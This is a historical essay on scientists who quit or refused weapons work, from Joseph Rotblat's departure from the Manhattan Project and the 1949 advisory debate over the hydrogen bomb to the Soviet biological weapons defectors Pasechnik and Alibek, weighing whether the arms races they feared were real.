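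Perhaps Rotblat wanted to leave and Chadwick had his own reasons for agreeing. Chadwick also saw advantages in having him back at Liverpool, where he could rebuild the physics department and collate the data that British scientists brought home from America. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure far more complicated than Rotblat's account of it but "no less noble". Rotblat himself warned at the start of his essay, *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), that he had left out personal matters and that they were not unimportant. His break with weapons work was also slower than the story suggests, since for some years after the war he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. All this makes him a less perfect example, but readers can still judge the reason he gave for leaving on its merits.

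### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. He learned their reasons for staying in conversations before he announced his departure and long afterwards. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to oppose any further use once there was peace. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded all these people as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

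Curiosity and ambition are poor reasons, because they would justify working on almost any weapon. The argument about American lives is much better. It appeals to a special duty to protect fellow citizens, which an atomic bomb, unlike a doomsday machine, could plausibly help to fulfil. It would reasonably have carried more weight with an American than with Rotblat. But it had nothing to do with a race to build the bomb first. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Los Alamos staff commonly knew Japan lacked the resources to make one. A scientist who had joined to deter Hitler therefore needed to make a new decision about whether to build a bomb for use against Japan, and many apparently never did. The physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

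Leaving the decision to the government is reasonable if the government shares the scientists' purpose. Many scientists had joined the project to build a bomb before Germany did, but the government had a different purpose that did not depend on that race. As early as May 1943, the committee that oversaw the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. In March 1945, Groves recorded a conversation in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

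Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory stayed and objected. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before considering an attack on a city. A panel of scientific advisers that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and the government followed their advice. Franck's group could make its case to officials, a chance Rotblat lost when he left, but neither his departure nor their protest prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

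### Whether there was a race

Germany did start first, when its army and research council brought physicists together to study fission in April 1939. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on it that August. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* that until 1942 the Americans mostly thought they were trying to catch up. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. The physicists expected the work to take three or four years, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. German research continued on a small scale as the American project became enormous.

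The Germans were further behind than they later suggested. They never built a working reactor, which they would have needed to make plutonium for a bomb. After the war Heisenberg wrote that his last attempt, in April 1945, had failed for lack of a fairly small amount of uranium. Park and colleagues examined surviving uranium cubes from the programme and modelled the experiment. They calculated that each round of fissions would have caused only about 94% as many in the next, so the chain reaction died out. Sustaining it would have taken about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, which slows the neutrons. Germany did not have that much of either. A uranium bomb would not have required a reactor, but the Germans would have had to separate the rare form of uranium it uses. According to Ord, that task took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

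Haydn Belfield, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, argues that the Allied scientists sped up the development of a dangerous weapon because they mistakenly believed they were in a race. He thinks the United States would not have made such a large effort if leading physicists had not urged it to and then joined in. They may have brought the bomb forward by about ten years. Belfield suggests that if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. He concludes that scientists should check that a race exists before joining it.

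One reply is that the fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. A German chemist had discovered fission, and Rotblat had read a German article that mentioned possible military uses. Within weeks, Germany had overrun Poland. If the scientists had wrongly dismissed the German programme, Hitler could have become the only owner of the bomb. Belfield largely accepts this, saying the scientists were arguably right to join given what they knew. But the reply defends joining better than it defends staying. By 1944 Rotblat and anyone else at Los Alamos could see from the scale of the American work that a German bomb was unlikely. They couldn't all confirm it because Groves, according to his biographer Stan Norris, tried to limit what they learned from Alsos so that they would keep working. They no longer had that excuse after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

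How much the scientists sped things up is also uncertain. Ord writes that the Einstein letter led to a badly run committee that achieved little for almost three years. The Americans committed themselves only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, visited to find out why they had ignored the British results. This supports Belfield's claim that scientists had great influence. But it also makes a ten-year delay harder to predict, because a single persuasive visitor could have started the project at almost any time.

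The Soviet Union might also have built the bomb first. It had an official nuclear programme from 1939, cut it back when Germany invaded in 1941, and by 1943 had only about 20 scientists working on it. Soviet spies then got a lot of information from the Manhattan Project, which helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949. Without an American project to copy, it would probably have taken longer. But if the United States wasn't trying, the Soviet Union might still have finished first, and Stalin would then have been the only leader with atomic bombs. Belfield's hopeful version of the 1950s has to be weighed against that possibility. But Rotblat and most of his colleagues had not come to Los Alamos because of the Soviet danger, and in 1944 the Soviet Union was an ally with a very small programme.

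### Physicists who refused from the start

A few physicists never joined the wartime project. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among those who refused any involvement. Meitner had helped work out the theory of fission after fleeing Nazi Germany for Sweden. In 1943 she turned down an invitation to join the British team going to Los Alamos, reportedly saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome and then moved to Canada, also declined on moral grounds to join the Allied work.

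Meitner and Rasetti objected to making the weapon at all, so their decision did not depend on intelligence about Germany. Wertenstein took a similar position in August 1939, when his own country was about to be invaded. Their refusals were closer to a moral prohibition than anything Rotblat did, and they carried a greater risk, because if every Allied physicist had refused and Germany had pressed on, Hitler might have had the only bomb. But people who refuse at the outset never contribute to the project, and they don't have to overcome the momentum of work they have already done. Rotblat's early experiments in Liverpool, which he could not undo by leaving, may have done more for the bomb than he could have done by staying at Los Alamos.

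### Which conditions the case meets

The Manhattan Project was an American programme justified as a race to build the bomb before Germany. Rotblat was a Polish citizen working on it as part of a British team, so he didn't face the full conflict between conscience and loyalty to his own country.

The Manhattan Project was not expected to cause a global catastrophe. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but a few of them could not destroy the world. Rotblat knew at Los Alamos about early work on the hydrogen bomb, and Bohr had warned him about an arms race, so he could imagine how the project might eventually lead to a global disaster, but that would have depended on many later decisions by governments. There was no good defence against an atomic bomb, so Rotblat had counted on the threat of retaliation. He later decided that this would not have worked against Hitler, who would have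 used the bomb whatever the consequences (Underwood, *Joseph Rotblat*, 2009).

The refusal rule would therefore not have required Rotblat to leave, and the colleagues who stayed did not break it. He acted on a narrower principle, that people who join a dangerous programme for a particular reason should leave when that reason no longer holds. The principle is useful, and many of his colleagues would have done well to apply it. But it does not settle whether people should take part when a rival really is close to finishing the weapon. If Chadwick had told him Germany was about to build a bomb, Rotblat would presumably have stayed.

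Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and "cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way" in a similar situation. He thought that people abandon their moral standards once a war begins, and that scientists should therefore work above all to prevent war.

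## The advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had predicted that this would take four or five years from the end of the war, but officials and members of Congress reacted as if it were a great surprise. Some of them wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years without giving it much priority. Edward Teller now called for an all-out effort and warned his colleagues that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, the American situation would be "hopeless".

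The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, took the question to its General Advisory Committee. Oppenheimer chaired this panel of nine scientists and engineers, which included Fermi, Conant and the physicist Isidor Rabi. *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), reports that the commission asked whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether a Super would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. The commission also asked how much money, scientific talent and plant capacity the weapon would require.

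Eight members met in Washington over the last weekend of October. Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds from the start, while Fermi at first thought the country had to explore it and could decide later whether to use it. Oppenheimer had written to Conant a week earlier that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring it. By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort, and Oppenheimer later said Conant had done much to change his mind.

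### What the committee knew about the weapon

The proposed bomb would almost certainly need tritium as well as the deuterium that the Berkeley theorists had considered in 1942. Tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but it is made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium. The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Only exploding a design could confirm that it worked, and finding one that did might take many tests.

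Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical problems to disguise a moral objection. Herbert York, a physicist who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejects this charge in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He argues that, given the state of the technology, the committee could hardly have made a more positive forecast.

The committee also thought the bomb's power had no inherent limit. Deuterium is cheap, and once a bomb could ignite some of it, designers could add more to get a proportionally larger explosion. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. One delivered by ship could be larger still, which worried the advisers because the United States had far more major port cities than the Soviet Union.

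More power did not bring a proportional military advantage, though. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, calculated that thirty atomic bombs could be as effective as one Super against any realistic target. One Super would use as much fissionable material and reactor time as about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that a Super would cost only two or three times less per square mile destroyed.

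Radioactivity was harder to assess. In 1949 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman a memorandum from the commissioners, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. The commissioners saw a possibility that perhaps ten of these bombs would dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, but they were still waiting for even a tentative answer. Nothing else in the advice came as close to describing a catastrophe to be expected by default, and this was only a possibility. In the spring of 1954 the United States exploded six superbombs in one series of tests. The fallout did serious harm but did not cause a global catastrophe.

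### The two annexes

All eight advisers hoped the world could avoid the weapon and agreed that an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong "at the present moment". They disagreed about how binding an American commitment not to build it should be, so they attached two statements to the report.

Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others signed it with him. They argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh" any military advantage. They said that anyone who used a Super would be deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide because its power had no limit. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. They were less absolute in the next sentence, which said mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon until the climate of world opinion changed.

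Oppenheimer had trouble explaining this wording at his security hearing in 1954. In the transcript printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. A lawyer then read the word "never" back to him and asked whether the annex opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered that it had opposed the programme itself.

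The majority thought it uncertain that the Soviet Union would have a Super within ten years, but their main argument was that an American one would not deter it from building its own. If the Soviets then used theirs, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective to the use of a super". The majority also hoped that the United States could, by its example in holding back, put some limit on how total a war could become.

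Fermi and Rabi used even stronger moral language in the minority annex. They wrote that because the weapon's destructiveness had no limit, its existence and the knowledge of how to build it were a danger to all humanity. They called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to announce that starting such a programme was wrong on fundamental ethical principles. They also proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

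Fermi and Rabi's pledge would not have needed inspectors. A country could not develop a Super without testing it, and other countries could probably detect the test from a distance, as the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic explosion. But a test would reveal a breach only after the cheating country had done most of the work, so the other side would start years behind. Fermi and Rabi thought that the American stock of atomic bombs protected against this danger too, because it provided adequate means of retaliation if anyone produced or used a Super.

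The minority therefore condemned the weapon more strongly than the majority did, but were less committed to renouncing it. In the part of the report that all eight members approved, they explained that some of them wanted to make the renunciation depend on the Soviet response. Galison and Bernstein find this condition poorly explained. If a Soviet Super would have made an American one necessary, Fermi and Rabi needed to say why, since they also believed that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. And if the weapon was evil in any light, it would still have been evil if the Soviets had refused to sign a pledge.

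Both groups believed that the United States could deter the use of a Super with the bombs it already had, so the weapon had a countermeasure even though there was no defence against it. The project was a national programme, and its supporters argued that the country was in a race. But building the bomb was expected to lead to a more dangerous arms race, and a global catastrophe would have followed only if governments used many of these weapons. The refusal rule therefore did not apply, but the advisers still thought the weapon was too dangerous to build.

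Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, denied that the Super was morally different from other bombs. He asked Truman how scorching 1,000 square miles with one Super differed from destroying the same area with 143 atomic bombs. The question was awkward for advisers who relied on atomic reprisals, because reprisals as effective as the Super would kill about as many people. DuBridge replied that a person could oppose the Super without thinking the atomic bomb was moral. If the country's moral position was already bad, he asked, why make it worse? Fermi added that commanders could use atomic bombs more selectively. These answers show that the Super would have been a change for the worse, but they don't show that it was the first weapon with which a country could commit genocide.

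### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against building the weapon. In the memorandum that Lilienthal sent to Truman, Gordon Dean, who was in the minority, warned that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and to build the bomb if that failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States had none. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how setting an example could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm.

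Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence for a joint recommendation. Lilienthal reluctantly agreed with the other two that the work should continue at least as far as a test. On 31 January 1950 they took this recommendation to Truman, who approved it in a seven-minute meeting and announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. In March, after learning that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, Truman also secretly approved preparations for production. He never offered Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

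In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% supported the bomb and 18% opposed it, but about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. Many scientists thought they had lost the argument because of secrecy. Truman had forbidden government employees and scientific advisers, the people who knew most about the matter, to discuss it publicly.

### Opponents who joined the work

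Bethe was free to speak publicly because he did not sit on the committee, and he also refused to work on the weapon. Teller tried to recruit him in October 1949, and Bethe seriously considered going. He then had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down. In February 1950 he told the director of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he would not even take part in discussions of it. He added that he might change his mind if war broke out.

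War broke out in Korea that June, and Bethe reluctantly agreed to be a consultant. He still hoped the bomb would prove impossible, so that neither country could have it. For a while this looked likely. Fermi had also gone to Los Alamos, and his calculations with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1950 suggested that burning deuterium would die out. The estimated need for tritium had grown too. Dean told Congress that the country might have to give up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs to get one hydrogen bomb.

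In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design. Earlier designs used a fission explosion to heat the fusion fuel. In the new one, X-rays from the fission explosion would supply the energy to compress it. Nuclei packed closely together collide more often, so the fuel could burn before it lost too much heat. A weapon that had looked impossibly expensive now seemed practical and fairly cheap. Bethe then joined the effort in earnest because he believed that the Soviets could make the same discovery and that the United States had to build the weapon first.

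Bethe had said all along that he would help if the Soviets might get the hydrogen bomb first, so his change of course was less abrupt than it looks. But he didn't know whether they were trying to build one. Bethe (1954) thought the evidence that they had started by 1949 was no stronger than the evidence that they hadn't. He also never answered the argument he had made on television in February 1950, when he asked whether Americans should defend human dignity by obliterating every Russian city. A Soviet hydrogen bomb was a reason to want a deterrent, but the advisers had argued that atomic bombs already provided one.

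Oppenheimer also supported the new design. In 1954 he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what physicists knew by 1951.

This is a weak defence of the change. The new design did answer the practical objections about tritium and cost. But the committee already thought the bomb could probably be built when it made its moral argument, having put the chance of success above one half. The new design made the bomb no less destructive and no less likely to kill civilians. A better defence is that the discovery ended the hope that both countries might fail, and so made a Soviet bomb more likely. Oppenheimer did not entirely give up on restraint. In 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that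 wanted to prevent the first full test and seek an agreement with Moscow to ban such tests, but it found no support in Washington.

Some scientists chose not to work on the bomb. Richard Feynman turned down a plea from his former teacher John Wheeler to join the group Wheeler was setting up for the project at Princeton. Wheeler put the chance of war by September 1951 at 40% or more. Teller complained that the advisers' attitude was making it hard to recruit. It is not clear that this delayed the bomb. Teller believed it could have arrived four years earlier if Oppenheimer had supported it from 1945, but Bethe thought more staff would not have helped because the successful design came from an unpredictable inspiration.

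### An engineer who left

Harry Ellsberg, a structural engineer, quit his job after his firm asked him in late 1949 to design a plant that would produce material for the hydrogen bomb, according to his son Daniel's *Building a Better Bomb* (Ellsberg, 2009). He had designed large aircraft factories during the war, and the job he quit was leading structural engineering for the expansion of the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Daniel did not learn why his father had left until 1978, when Harry was 89.

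Harry had disliked working on the atomic bomb but had accepted that the country needed it against the Russians. He could not accept a bomb 1,000 times more powerful. He joked to his deputy that the government had an A-bomb, now wanted an H-bomb, and would go on until it had a Z-bomb. He was also distressed about radioactive waste, which he expected to leak and make parts of his country uninhabitable for thousands of years. He traced his change of heart to John Hersey's book *Hiroshima*, which his son had brought home in tears.

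The story depends on Harry's memory, in old age, of events almost thirty years earlier, and on his son Daniel's account of their conversation. Daniel at first doubted the date because the project was still secret and Truman had not yet approved it. Harry replied that somebody had to plan the plant in advance and that he had the necessary security clearance. This is plausible, because in October 1949 the committee recommended new reactors that could make tritium along with other materials. It wanted the contractors to understand that the reactors were not a step towards the Super, but Harry's employers apparently told him they were.

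He had no other job to go to and was out of work for almost a year. The firm then dropped the contract and invited him back, and he stayed until he retired. He had told some of his superiors why he was leaving but not his family, who were not cleared to know. As with Rotblat, secrecy kept his refusal from influencing other people. He knew of nobody else on the project who quit. His case is still useful because the programme needed a large factory as much as it needed a bomb design, and he withheld his help before construction began.

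### Whether restraint would have worked

The United States kept its lead in the race that followed. The main tests, with the sizes York gives, were:

| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first superbomb device, 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb, 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb powered partly by fusion, a few hundred kilotons |
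| 1 March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo, suitable for delivery by aircraft, 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true superbomb, a few megatons |

The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 used a large amount of fissionable material to burn a small amount of fusion fuel, and it was probably less powerful than King. It is often called the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which makes the race look closer than it was. The Soviets matched Mike three years after the Americans tested it, and Castle Bravo about twenty months after.

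York uses these dates to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. In the worst case he finds plausible, the Soviets would still have tested their superbomb in November 1955. Their test of August 1953 would have alerted the Americans, who would have begun a crash programme with faster computers and more experience of fusion than they had in 1950. York estimates that the Americans would have had a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little because a country needs years to produce such weapons in quantity. In the meantime the United States would have had King and a large stock of smaller atomic bombs.

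York thinks a later Soviet bomb was more likely. The Mike test showed Soviet designers that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. Without Mike, he suggests, they might not have tested a superbomb until 1957 or 1958. It was even possible that neither country would have had one until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could have agreed to limit it. York puts the chance of this at much less than even, but he considers it worth a small risk.

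Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did much to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, disagreed with the American advisers. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could.

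During the committee's October 1949 meeting, Oppenheimer told a colleague over lunch that the Soviets would not build a hydrogen bomb if the Americans did not. He was almost certainly wrong. The American Institute of Physics history *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* reports that by June 1948, more than a year before the meeting, Sakharov's mentor Igor Tamm was leading a group that helped to study a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov had declined to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he preferred basic science, but in 1948 he was part of Tamm's group. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* recounts his recollection that nobody asked whether he wanted to take part, and that he remained convinced the work was necessary.

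York's argument withstands this objection better than Oppenheimer's, since York assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. York and Sakharov mainly disagree about how much the Soviets could have gained. Sakharov understood the Soviet system from the inside, but in 1949 he was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's strategic decisions. Stalin also died in March 1953, more than two years before the Soviet superbomb could have been ready even in York's worst case, so it would have been his successors who exploited it.

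York's estimate of the delay is less certain, because it assumes that Soviet designers would have been slow to find the better design without an American example. It is still unclear how they found it so quickly. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* notes that Sakharov kept his promise to protect state secrets and described the design ideas only in very general terms. But even in York's worst case, which assumes no delay, the United States would probably have been safe. Waiting would therefore have added little risk, mainly because the country already had a deterrent. The same reasoning would not apply to a weapon that made existing deterrents useless.

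### Advising and refusing

Rabi raised the question of refusal on the first Saturday of the committee's debate. According to Lilienthal's diary, Rabi thought the government would go ahead and the only question was who would be willing to join. When Lilienthal told the committee about Truman's decision, some members asked whether they should resign. He urged them to stay, and they did. Ellsberg says it was Acheson who persuaded Oppenheimer and Conant to stay, to avoid drawing public attention to their objections. Rabi later became a consultant to Wheeler's group at Princeton.

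People who advise their government against a weapon can lose the argument and still accept that an elected president has the right to decide. This is a reasonable position for the majority, who had mostly weighed the dangers of the Super against its military value, since Truman was entitled to weigh them differently. It is harder to defend for Fermi and Rabi, who had called it wrong in principle to start the programme, because Truman's approval did not change the principle. They could say that they had wanted the United States to renounce the weapon only if the Soviets agreed to do the same, but nobody had asked the Soviets.

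Refusal might also have had more influence than advice. The commissioners had told Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and they doubted it could get that support unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. The eight advisers gave Truman their opinion but left open whether they would take part. If they had said in advance that they would not help, and had encouraged others to refuse, Truman would have had to consider whether the project could succeed without them.

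The advisers who stayed kept their access to secret information and a chance to argue for restraint, but their influence did not last. Lewis Strauss, a former commissioner who had pressed for the bomb, compared relying on Oppenheimer to giving a campaign to a commander who did not want to fight. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge when their terms ended in 1952. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that dealt at length with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although he had supported the new design since 1951.

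## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the scientists who left it

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or the toxins they produce to cause disease. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Soviet leaders appear to have distrusted the announcement, and at the end of 1971 they approved a huge expansion of their own programme, which dated from 1928. Sakharov thought Stalin would have reacted in much the same way to American restraint over the hydrogen bomb.

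In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that a British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the final text agreed by the Americans and Soviets left out both. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons. Other countries could not disprove this without inspections.

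### Biopreparat

Much of the expanded programme belonged to Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. Urban (1993) reports in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* that General V. I. Ogarkov began setting up its institutes in 1973. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that the Soviet Union's large civilian biotechnology industry made this cover believable, but that Biopreparat answered to the Ministry of Defence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, said Biopreparat had 25,000 employees. Ken Alibek, its second-in-command from 1988 to 1992, put the number at 32,000 and said that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole programme.

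Alibek (1998) told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* that Soviet planners thought the best agents were those with "no prevention and no cure". If a vaccine or treatment existed, the programme looked for a variant that would defeat it. Alibek contrasted this with the American programme before 1969, which required a vaccine or treatment for any agent its scientists studied. This slightly overstates the difference, because the American rule was meant to protect the researchers, and Leitenberg reports that the Americans had also tried to produce strains that resisted antibiotics.

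### What the staff could know

Few people in the programme knew enough to judge it as a whole. The Soviet Union classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and only people with a special "F clearance" could know about it. Biopreparat's managers took no part in decisions about strategy. When Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme, asked former staff how the armed forces had planned to use the weapons, the scientists could only guess from what military colleagues had told them.

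The work was also divided between sites. Pasechnik's institute was in the middle of Leningrad, so it used harmless vaccine strains, while a plant outside Moscow handled the dangerous bacteria. A technician in Leningrad could have worked for years without touching anything that would start an epidemic. Army officers at Biopreparat carried papers identifying them as civilians, and senior staff had orders to be careful what they told junior staff.

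But secrecy also suited people who preferred not to know. In his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek describes a 1988 meeting with three colonels who wanted to arm long-range missiles with disease agents. They did not tell him which cities they would target, and he did not ask. He writes that he can't remember "giving a moment's thought" to having just planned to kill millions of people. Alibek thought the plan was real, but it was less advanced than his account suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a missile system.

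### Vladimir Pasechnik

Pasechnik was 38 when Biopreparat offered him his own institute in 1975. He told Urban that nobody explained the institute's purpose to him directly and he worked it out from top-secret documents. By 1984 he could hardly have been unaware of it, because Biopreparat's council ordered intensive work on plague. He thought plague would probably be of little use on a battlefield, where the fighting might be over before anyone fell ill, but could kill about half the people in a city of 100,000.

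Pasechnik stayed for another five years. In late October 1989 he defected to Britain while travelling on business, according to the National Security Archive. (Zilinskas gives the date as March, but Leitenberg also says October.) He said he left out of "disgust" and to "help stop the programme". He also said he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. This is a little hard to believe of a man in his position, since the Soviet Union had signed the treaty openly.

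Pasechnik did not tell Urban whether he had believed in a secret American programme. He had probably heard of one, because every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended compulsory briefings on it by the KGB, the Soviet security service. But he said he left because of the nature of the work, a reason that would have applied even if the briefings had been true.

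His defection gave Western governments their first detailed view of Biopreparat. In March 1990 Britain and the United States jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme, and over the next year or so their leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing destroying the stockpiles since 1986, but apparently nobody began to do so until late 1989. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, published under his original name, Alibek said that Western pressure from 1989 was the starting point for dismantling the programme.

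### Ken Alibek

Alibek was an army doctor from Kazakhstan who spent seventeen years in Biopreparat. He writes that for a long time he saw no contradiction between the doctor's oath to preserve life and preparing for mass murder. Like his colleagues, he "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement. The US Army still had a medical research unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of its weapons work, and he assumed that the medical research was a cover, as it was at Biopreparat.

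By 1991 Alibek had lobbied hard to close the Soviet programme. He told Frontline that he "strongly believed" the United States had its own programme until he visited the country, but his memoir suggests that he had already begun to doubt this. Then, a few weeks before the visit, a military intelligence officer showed him satellite photographs of suspicious buildings at American sites. Alibek was stunned, and wondered whether his chief, General Yuri Kalinin, had been right to keep the Soviet programme going.

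The visit in December 1991 was part of an exchange of inspections that followed the Western protests. At Fort Detrick the Soviet delegation insisted on seeing a building that their intelligence officers thought was a weapons test chamber. It held a pile of grey powder, which one colonel tasted and found to be road salt. In Arkansas the former weapons buildings were dusty and rusting, and Alibek picked up a notebook from the floor with entries from 1973. He learned that the Americans had two anthrax specialists at one site, while the Soviet programme had two thousand. He concluded that the United States no longer had a biological weapons programme.

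Alibek's superiors did not want to hear this. Kalinin had told a member of the delegation to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons. Alibek told Frontline that another general had threatened to fire his subordinates if they found none. The delegation's report contained no such evidence, but Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that it did. Alibek called this the last straw and resigned from Biopreparat early in 1992, and Kalinin called him a traitor.

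The visit does not fully explain why he left. His letter of resignation from the army had been in Kalinin's safe since the failed coup of August 1991, four months before he saw the American sites. The Soviet Union broke up while he was away, which made him a foreigner in Russia. He considered moving to Kazakhstan, but in June 1992 officials there offered to make him a major general if he ran a new "medical-biological directorate". He told them that the 1972 treaty prohibited such work and walked out. He fled to the United States with his family later that year.

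### The imaginary American programme

The premise that the Soviet Union was in a race with the United States had some basis at first. The United States had a large biological weapons programme until 1969, and Alibek later discovered that the two countries had sometimes experimented with the same agents less than a year apart.

American deception then made the premise easier to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the programme was continuing in secret, and officials in Washington did not find out and stop them until 1971. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had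 not affected the decision to break the treaty. He adds that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, but this is weak evidence about a decision made about fifteen years earlier.

Some Soviet scientists had their own reasons to promote the premise. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years, leaving Soviet biology far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks he got it by arguing that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to make weapons. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists agreed that he had no personal interest in the weapons.

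By the time the premise reached ordinary staff, the KGB was presenting it as fact. Some staff saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas believes senior intelligence officers knew the truth and did not pass it on, and Alibek came to the same view. Neither can prove it, but Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed work was going on.

The premise that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme survived because its supporters could explain away any evidence against it. If the Americans closed their weapons laboratories, supporters assumed they had moved the work to universities and private companies. When his American hosts answered every question without hesitation, Alibek at first thought they had rehearsed well. Soviet officials were hiding their own weapons programme behind civilian institutes, so they found it natural to suspect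 the Americans of doing the same. They could have tested the premise by asking what they would expect to see if the United States really had stopped, and the answer would have been much like what Alibek saw in Arkansas.

Even a real American programme would not have justified the Soviet one, though it would have been a good reason to develop vaccines and press for inspections. The Soviet Union had to keep its biological weapons secret, and a weapon the enemy doesn't know about can't deter an attack. It also had nuclear weapons for retaliation. In the late 1960s some officials in the Ministry of Defence opposed biological weapons partly because Soviet nuclear strength made them unnecessary.

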